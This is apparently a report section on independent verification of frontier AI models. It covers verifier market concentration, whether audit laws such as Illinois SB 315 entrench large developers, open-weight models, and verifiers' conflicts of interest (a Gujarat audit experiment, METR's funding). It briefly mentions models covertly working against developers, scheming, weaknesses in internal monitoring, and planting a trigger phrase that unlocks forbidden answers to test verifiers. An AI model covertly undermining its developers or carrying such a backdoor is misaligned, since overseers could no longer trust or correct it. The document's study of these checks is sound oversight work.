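Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with only one firm scores 10,000, and a market with many tiny firms scores close to zero. The verification markets below are hypothetical.

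| Verifiers and their market shares | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with 10% each | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
| Five with 20% each | 5 × 20² | 2,000 |
| Two of those five merge | 40² + 3 × 20² | 2,800 |
| One with 60%, four with 10% each | 60² + 4 × 10² | 4,000 |

The 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market with five equal verifiers would exceed that threshold, and the market with one dominant verifier would be at more than twice the threshold. The guidelines presume that a merger may harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. A merger between two of the five equal verifiers would raise the index by 800 points.

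A market needs at least six equal verifiers to score below 1,800. Connecticut's pilot programme allows the state to choose at most five, so a market made up only of those verifiers could not score below 2,000. That limit may be sensible in a pilot, when the state has to supervise each verifier closely, but a permanent limit of five would create a concentrated market by law.

The index was designed for mergers and can miss important sources of power. Five verifiers with equal shares would score 2,000 even if one foundation funded them all and could close any of them by withdrawing its money. They would get the same score if they all used the same test suite, although a fault in it would mislead all five. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that evaluators with shared social circles and similar ideas about AI risk could become a "monoculture". Such verifiers might all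 overlook the same danger even if they shared no funder or software.

A verifier with a small share of the whole market can also have a monopoly over one subject. OpenAI has four assessors, but each has a different job. ITPro reports that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Having four assessors is much less of a safeguard if only one of them examines any given question.

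A verifier's market share also depends on what is counted. METR's share would be close to zero if measured by fees from developers, because it says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but large if measured by access to unreleased models. The index also counts only sellers. Verifiers of frontier models have very few possible customers, so even a dominant verifier may have little bargaining power against a developer that is free to refuse verification.

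### Nadella's "handful of entities"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development and placing independent evaluators inside companies. During the debate over that proposal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X on 13 September 2026 that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and must have "broad representation across the ecosystem, countries, and fields, including academia".

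News organisations disagreed about what "this" meant. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* took it to mean the governance of frontier AI, and The Tribune (2026) also put the word "governance" before the quotation, although Nadella did not use it in the sentence quoted. NDTV Profit's *AI Slowdown Debate* took it to mean the efforts he had just endorsed, which included embedded evaluators and other ways to turn safety promises into working mechanisms. That reading fits best because, in The Tribune's account, the warning directly follows his support for those efforts.

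Nadella was therefore probably talking about the whole system for making AI development safe, including verifiers. He did not claim that verifiers had too much power, and Free Press Journal's *Trust The Model The Least* reports that he called for independent audits and industry standards the following month. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, because it develops its own models and offers customers those of other companies, so it would lose if a few rival developers set the rules.

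Even if only two or three organisations could run the tests, broad representation in choosing them, including academics and several governments, could limit the verifiers' power over what counts as safe. Broad representation would do less about the secrets verifiers learn, or about developers having no other verifier to turn to.

### Too small to be powerful?

Many people think today's verifiers have far too little power. According to CNBC, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability programme at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the system of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

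The gap is wider inside the companies, where only part of a verifier's staff works on any one developer. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and METR also has six at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in comments published by Global Security Mag in October 2026. He contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, who rotate between posts and follow practices established over decades. He thought six people with employee-level access would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would have to leave some things unexamined.

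These numbers are good evidence that verifiers can check only a small part of what developers do. They are weaker evidence about how much power verifiers hold, because that depends on what happens as a result of a verdict. If the law required one person's signature before every release, that person would have great power over developers despite having almost no ability to examine them. A verifier with a thousand staff could learn a great deal about developers and still have little influence over them if it had no right to publish its findings.

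Verifiers currently lack staff and authority, so they have little power over developers. Legislation could give them authority faster than anyone can train the staff. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be checked by a licensed IVO every six months. If such requirements take effect while experts are still scarce, a few organisations could gain legal power over developers that they are too small to examine properly.

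## Does required verification favour the largest AI developers?

An audit takes up a far larger share of a start-up's revenue than of a frontier company's, so large developers could gain from an audit law meant to restrain them. This is the entrenchment argument, which rests on economic theory older than the AI industry.

### Why a company might want regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought established companies would often prefer protection from new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, while the number of licensed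 carriers kept falling.

On this theory, leading AI developers should want a law requiring a licence to release a model. They would benefit much less from an audit that cannot block a release. But Stigler also expected small companies to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under US oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import the equivalent of 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. His theory is therefore compatible with an audit law that exempts small developers.

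An assessment in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, praises Stigler's article but says the "as a rule" claim goes too far. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman also takes a more moderate view than Stigler, pointing out that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. The trials that US regulators require are far easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones, and the costs of the 2010 banking reforms led many small banks to close. An audit law could likewise make AI safer and help the largest developers.

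Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such laws win support. While reviewing proposed US regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists publicly support these laws on moral grounds, which makes the laws respectable. Bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut.

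Yandle's theory predicts that safety campaigners and large developers will ally in support of AI verification. The R Street Institute, which applies the theory to AI regulation, argues that such alliances can help established companies as much as direct lobbying would. The campaigners may be sincere and may be right about the danger. But bootleggers gain only because the law shuts their competitors' businesses, so the theory fits an audit law only if the law hurts competitors of the developers who support it.

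*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring tools, campaigned for New York City's law requiring independent audits of such tools. Pymetrics had already created its own audit tool. It worked with a political strategy firm that found seven co-sponsors for the bill and recruited grassroots groups to vouch for it to legislators. This shows that a company may seek an audit requirement it is ready to meet, although the paper gives no evidence that the law took business from Pymetrics' rivals.

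Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company gains from a rule that also costs it money. Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less or charge more, which lets the dominant firm raise its own price. Holding its sales constant, the dominant firm gains if

rise in its price > rise in its own average cost.

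Suppose an audit adds 0.4 per cent of revenue to a large developer's costs. The developer gains if weaker competition lets it raise prices by more than 0.4 per cent. Unlike in a price war, it doesn't have to lose money first or drive competitors out of business.

However, Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which rise with each sale. An audit fee is mostly fixed, so a small developer that has paid it has little reason to sell less. A large developer therefore gains mainly when the fee makes competitors close or deters new ones from starting.

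### A hypothetical $2 million audit

Suppose an annual audit costs every developer $2 million, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. The table shows the fee as a share of revenue, first if every developer must pay it and then if the law covers only developers with revenue above $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Everyone must have an audit | Only developers above $500 million |
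|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without a threshold, the audit takes 100 times as large a share of revenue from the $5 million company as from the $500 million one, and few companies could survive paying that share. With the threshold, the small company pays nothing, so the large developer cannot use the audit to raise that company's costs. Among the companies that pay, smaller ones still spend a larger share of their revenue, though the difference would shrink if auditors charged more to examine companies with more systems.

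The threshold also gives companies a reason to avoid growing past it. Suppose a developer keeps 20 per cent of any extra revenue as profit. If its revenue rises from $500 million to $505 million, it makes another $1 million in profit but owes $2 million for an audit. It would break even at $510 million, which a fast-growing company would soon pass. But if lawyers, staff time and new record-keeping brought the full cost to $20 million, the company would not break even until $600 million.

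A more serious problem is that revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with rich investors could train a highly capable model before it had sold anything. Guha and colleagues make a similar objection to a US Senate bill that would have required only companies with very many users to hold licences. They point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Legislators could instead set the threshold by the computing power used to train a model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed this in a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). A start-up that had spent $200 million on training would then need an audit even if it had no revenue, but the $2 million fee would be 1 per cent of that sum. However, small models keep catching up with larger ones, and Guha and colleagues warn that a computing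 threshold could miss the models that regulators care about.

The fee is only part of the burden. Guha and colleagues expect broad or vague audit requirements to cost more, because companies and auditors have to work out what the law demands. A large developer has lawyers to do this, but a start-up's engineers may have to stop their other work to do it. Companies that update their products continuously would also be disadvantaged if every update could require another audit. Anthropic has suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they check. That could spare small developers the fee, but their staff would still have to spend time on the audit.

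### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, change it and pass on the new version. Verification usually assumes that one company controls the system and can correct it, which is no longer true once the weights are published.

A verifier could audit the original developer before it publishes a model's weights. That would put the cost on the developer, which is probably best able to pay. But the result would apply only to the version the verifier saw. A user can remove the refusal training from a downloaded model, and the developer can't monitor what happens on someone else's computer. The most useful audit would therefore estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, though it couldn't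 show that every later version is safe.

The law could instead require an audit from everyone who alters the model. If 1,000 groups each published a modified version and each audit cost $2 million, the total would be $2 billion. Most of the groups would be students, researchers or small companies that could not pay, so they would stop publishing or publish anonymously. A narrower rule could apply only to changes that affect safety, but someone would have to decide which changes those are. Guha and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty for AI regulation, because a quick update may fix a danger and a new audit would delay the fix.

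Verifiers could also check the organisation that uses the model. A hospital that runs a modified version can show them which version it has and how staff supervise it. This works for hospitals and banks, but not for criminals who run the model at home, because they will not volunteer for an audit.

Developers that sell access to models on their own servers could gain from rules that open-weight developers cannot meet, such as a requirement that every developer monitor its users or be able to withdraw a model. OpenAI can do both with a model on its own servers, but no developer can do either once the weights are public. Stigler described a similar pattern from the 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana let lorries carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

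A strict rule might still be right if an open-weight model were dangerous enough, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. But the rule would also make faults harder to find. Guha and colleagues note that open access helps outsiders discover them, as it has in cybersecurity. If fewer developers published their weights, researchers would depend more on whatever access the remaining companies chose to give them.

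### Evidence from data protection and medical devices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful test of whether a costly rule favours large companies, because it made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. Regulators began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology companies, or vendors, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date for tasks such as selling advertisements and measuring traffic.

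In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU users fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), estimates that this raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17 per cent. The increase came mainly from vendors that used personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it.

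The effect may not have lasted, since AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* describes the harm to competition as short-term. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to what AI audits would do, because the GDPR did not require a yearly outside audit and applied to a market with many small vendors, whereas frontier AI already has only a few developers.

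The small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, and they could have lost it even if they had spent nothing on compliance. In slides on the study, Johnson and colleagues suggest that larger firms have more resources for compliance, and that websites may prefer larger vendors because their products are better. Something similar could happen to a small AI developer even if a revenue threshold exempts it from audits. If a bank's lawyers prefer to buy from a company with an audit report, the exempt developer must pay for an audit anyway or lose the sale.

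Medical devices are a closer match in one respect, because the maker usually needs outside approval before selling a risky device. Guha and colleagues cite a study of new high-risk treatment devices that US regulators approved between 2001 and 2018. It found that only established companies offered meaningful competition for these devices. They also cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.141 billion, based on 63 of the 355 drugs and biological products approved between 2009 and 2018.

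These figures show that small companies find it hard to enter the market, but not how much of the difficulty comes from approval. The drug estimate covers all research and development, and designing devices also requires scarce expertise. Approval by a US agency is a heavier requirement than an audit that leaves the developer free to release its model.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has more in common with proposals for AI verifiers, because private organisations called notified bodies assess most of the riskier devices. A small manufacturer has to pay for the assessment and find a notified body with time to do it. But the regulation also demands more clinical evidence than the rules it replaced, so if small manufacturers withdrew products after it took effect, outside certification might not be the cause. The same uncertainty would arise if an AI law made developers run expensive new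 tests as well as hire an auditor.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, it will require annual audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

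Auditors will have a right to see all the material they reasonably need. Their report must describe any important departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

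*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. That makes the law a weak barrier to newcomers. A developer that grows past $500 million can write a framework that suits its own methods, and it doesn't need the auditor's permission to release a model. A large open-weight developer can likewise write a framework that doesn't promise to monitor people who download its models.

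The barrier could rise as the audits develop. SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but the profession has hardly begun to develop these for AI. If auditors learn the work at two or three leading companies, they may come to treat those companies' methods as normal. A smaller developer with a different but equally safe method would then have to spend time defending it.

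A representative of TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, told legislators in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The objection has some merit, even though TechNet has an interest in avoiding regulation. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that trade groups also warned about effects on open-source work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Daily Herald reports that the Illinois House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

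### Self-interest or a burden accepted?

The entrenchment argument is an obvious explanation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's support, but it fits the terms of SB 315 poorly. Both companies can afford auditors and already work with outside evaluators, and they may hope that less prepared competitors will struggle. But the law exempts the small companies that an audit fee would hurt most, so Salop and Scheffman's condition is hard to satisfy. The most likely losers are companies with revenue a little above $500 million, and a $2 million audit would cost them less than 0.4 per cent of revenue.

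Events in other states also make it unlikely that the AI industry as a whole sees audits as a way to shut out competitors. New York's legislature first passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after what the NYU Stern Center describes as months of talks heavily influenced by industry. An early version of California's 2025 frontier AI law included annual audits, but the final version did not. Trade groups have also objected to later audit bills there. Large developers may disagree with the rest of the industry, and in Illinois OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of what the Center calls a fierce lobbying campaign against the bill.

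The alternative explanation is that the two companies accepted a burden that falls mainly on them. The text of the law supports this, but the burden is light. A check against their own promises restricts them little, and the maximum penalty of $3 million is small for companies of their size. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a law that could stop a release.

They may also have selfish reasons that have nothing to do with small competitors. A company that operates in every state saves money under one set of rules. When California adopted SB 813 and AB 1405, its laws on AI auditors, OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, according to CIO Dive. Supporting a mild law may help a company prevent a harsher one. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* reports, second-hand, that OpenAI had earlier backed a separate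 Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm. If so, OpenAI may have cared more about lawsuits than audits.

Amodei's June proposal would restrict Anthropic much more than SB 315 does. He wants qualified third parties to test the models that use the most computing power, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails. Anthropic would be one of the first companies to face such a decision, so the proposal is better evidence that the company would accept a limit on its power. Yet it also comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. A newcomer would have to pass before it could earn anything from its first large model, while established competitors could keep earning from models that had already passed.

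A company's support for a law is a poor guide to its motives, because sincere and self-interested developers could support the same law. Legislators also depend on the large developers for information about which tests are practical and what they cost. Even a well-meaning developer will tend to recommend tests that suit its own systems. Governments with their own technical staff or independent advice would more easily notice when a requirement benefits one company more than it improves safety.

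If developers must pass verification before releasing a model, newcomers could be at a disadvantage even if the fee is low and the test is fair. Verifiers can work faster for a developer whose systems they already know. If an established developer gets its result in three weeks and a start-up waits six months, the start-up could run out of money before anyone examines its model. Nadella's "handful of entities" would then be the developers as well as the verifiers. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each assessment and reserving places for first-time applicants, provided that verifiers had enough staff to meet the deadline without doing a worse job.

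## Can a verifier stay neutral when money, careers or beliefs tie it to developers?

A verifier may know a developer's systems well because the developer is its best customer, because its staff used to work there, or because the two share a view of what AI will do. These ties matter even when the verifier is honest, because so much of the work consists of doubtful cases that an honest person could settle either way.

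### Money

Under the developer-pays model, a developer chooses its verifier and pays the fee. This can bias the verifier's judgement calls without anyone lying, just as a release date can bias the developer's own. Suppose a verifier puts 1,000 dangerous requests to a model, and the standard allows 20 failures. The model plainly gives harmful help 10 times, and another 30 answers are hard to classify. The model passes with 10 failures if the verifier counts those 30 answers as refusals, but fails with 40 if it counts them as harmful. A verifier that hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to count them as refusals.

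Verification results would be biased even if verifiers never thought about their next contract, because some honest experts are stricter than others. Developers that can ask about a verifier's methods before hiring it will give more work to lenient verifiers, and strict ones may go out of business.

The usual cautionary example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The fraud makes Enron an extreme case, but the same fees would also have given Andersen a reason to be lenient with an honest client whose accounts were optimistic. The paper cites research on financial audits, which found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

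Defenders of the arrangement reply that an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, took that risk with Enron and did not survive the scandal. Reputation also protects the public only if someone eventually discovers the mistake. Enron ran out of money, which was hard to hide, but people might never learn that a verifier had passed an AI model with a concealed fault.

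Developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs under both Connecticut's pilot programme and the US federal bill that would make verification compulsory, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives would change a verifier's findings comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

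Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

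The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for audits by private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 of them under a new system, while the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of honest work.
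- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

To set the bonuses, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

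The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers then averaged the errors across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in their boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit. The false readings clustered just below it, where they would attract little attention.

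| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | About 29 in 100 | About 5 in 100 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. It also reduced air and water pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserves those for readings far above the limit.

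Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence in their data suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

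### What AI could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. However, the payments came from money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a pool that the audited companies fund themselves and can threaten to stop funding.

Random assignment would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all measure the same pollutants, but frontier AI has few developers, and there may be only one verifier with the skill to test for a particular danger, in which case random assignment would make no difference. Where two or three verifiers are qualified, an outside body could at least assign them, so that a developer couldn't dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

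Repeat checks would suit some claims well. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can save a copy of a model so that a second verifier can put the same questions to the same system. But no instrument can measure whether a safety team feels free to object to a release. Two verifiers with the same blind spot would also agree and both be wrong.

Accuracy bonuses have the same weakness. Auditors in Gujarat earned theirs by matching a physical measurement, but an AI verifier might have to match another verifier's opinion, which would discourage it from reporting anything the other had missed. Duflo and colleagues mention an alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could have someone plant a fault, such as a phrase that unlocks forbidden answers, in a copy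 of a model and pay more to verifiers who find it. This would reward skill at finding the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

Most governments would also lack the threat of penalties that made the reports matter. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Plants that expected honest reports to lead to such penalties had a reason to clean up. A developer that expects no consequences has much less reason to fix the problems an honest verifier finds.

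### Who pays today's verifiers

METR relies on donations from supporters including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, and takes no payment for its risk assessments. Its funding has grown quickly, with $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026. An earlier philanthropic project run from TED, the conference organisation, brought in about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

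METR accepts free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant". It could use donations to replace some of this free use, because anyone can buy access to a public model. But it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused, which gives the developer leverage over METR that donations can't remove.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular finding, but staff may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose them the next contract.

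The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their arrangement over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months. Anthropic says it will fund Accenture directly because the work is urgent, though it still favours pooled or public money in the long term. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, so it should be harder to intimidate than a small non-profit with a single large customer. But the managers of this contract may still care a great deal about renewing it.

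On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators inside AI companies. According to The Straits Times, they wanted evaluators to be free of ownership or control by frontier developers, to do no other significant business with them, and to receive no reward that depends on the findings. The second condition is the hardest for a consultancy to meet. If Accenture also earned large fees by helping clients use Anthropic's models, it would have the same combination of interests as Arthur Andersen.

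### Careers

A verifier can refuse a developer's money and still employ people who own part of the developer. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave to become assessors often cannot sell their shares for some time. Suppose an evaluator still holds $2 million of shares in her former employer, and a finding that delays a release would cut their value by 10 per cent. Reporting it would cost her $200,000, perhaps more than her annual salary. Apollo does not let anyone work on evaluations of a company in which they have a financial interest. The rule is sound, but a small verifier may have to exclude the people who know the company's systems best.

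Future jobs can affect an evaluator's neutrality as much as past ones. Even if a developer never mentions a job, an evaluator can realise that an offer might come, and that a reputation for being difficult might prevent it.

The shortage of experts makes these ties hard to avoid. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff also include former Anthropic employees. Posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes explained that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work at the developers. A verifier that avoided everyone with such connections would be formally more independent, but might not understand the evidence it was reviewing.

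Connections can also help an investigation, because employees may confide in someone they know, but doing so may put their jobs at risk. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed Balesni's claim that staff were now afraid to talk to evaluators. Whoever is right, employees who believe Balesni will be more careful about what they tell a verifier.

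### Beliefs

Evaluators' shared outlook, which could make them a "monoculture", can extend to the developers they check. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals. Many people at frontier developers believe this too, and some have known METR's staff for years.

Sharing a developer's outlook could make a verifier too lenient. The verifier may give the benefit of the doubt to colleagues it regards as allies, or worry that a damaging report will help a less careful competitor. Wijk and colleagues admitted that a similar concern, the risk of putting off other companies, had affected how they drafted their report on Hugging Face.

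The same outlook could also make a verifier too severe. Someone who expects AI systems to scheme may see scheming in a transcript where another reader would blame a badly written test. A verifier's beliefs affect which dangers it looks for, too.

Working side by side probably strengthens these effects. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. METR's six researchers at Anthropic have company laptops and office space, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The researchers will learn much more this way than they could from outside, but they may also come to like the people whose work they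 are judging.

### The dispute over METR

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It repeats this on its website, where it also acknowledges receiving free credits. The reply does not address ties to investors, who can have an interest in Anthropic's success without working there.

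Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, set out a more detailed version in an X post that received nearly 5 million views. Protos summarises his claims in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not verified them. Bass argues that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic bodies that support METR. Protos cites Forbes reports that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and that it could be as much as 0.8 per cent of the company. A stake of that size would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

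Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Critics also point out that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

Bass's argument holds only if the bodies he names give METR enough money for its loss to hurt and care about the value of Anthropic's shares when deciding on grants, and if METR's staff expect this and adjust their findings. Moskovitz's reply deals with his personal wealth, but a foundation whose shares fell would still have less to give away. METR's public list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which can pass on money from unnamed donors. The evidence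 therefore gives reason to ask who ultimately funds METR, but it doesn't show that anyone has influenced its work.

METR's published findings are good evidence against the claim that it simply approves whatever Anthropic does. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, which would be odd if METR were protecting Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, it also spent three weeks in early 2026 testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities, as it later did at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

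A finding that AI is accelerating faster than the public knew is weaker evidence against the charge of shared beliefs. It embarrasses Anthropic, but it also supports the case of the company's chief executive, who has been calling for the industry to slow down. An alarming report would not reassure a critic who thinks that Anthropic and the verifier both exaggerate the danger. Such a critic would want to know whether people who doubt the danger would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

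### New ties for old

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05 per cent of what each company invests in general-purpose AI:

contribution = 0.0005 × capital expenditure

A company investing $100 billion would owe $50 million, so the fund would grow with the industry. Verifiers would no longer have to please the company they were examining, but they would all have to please the people running the fund. If those people disliked a verifier's methods, it could lose every client at once, which no single developer can cause now. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, but they want the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, to start it and convene its founding members. Developers would also keep some influence over the fund if they could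 stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, but it would give more power to the government that collects the money.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which would make people wait before moving from a developer to a verifier or the reverse. This would weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make hiring much harder for small verifiers. Suppose a verifier wants to hire ten researchers, six of whom have just left developers. With a one-year wait, only four could start immediately, and the verifier might lose the other six unless it paid them while they waited. Researchers would also want higher pay if joining a verifier meant a year without work when they left. Large consultancies and verifiers with rich donors could best afford this, so a rule meant to weaken ties to developers could make verifiers more dependent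 on other funders.

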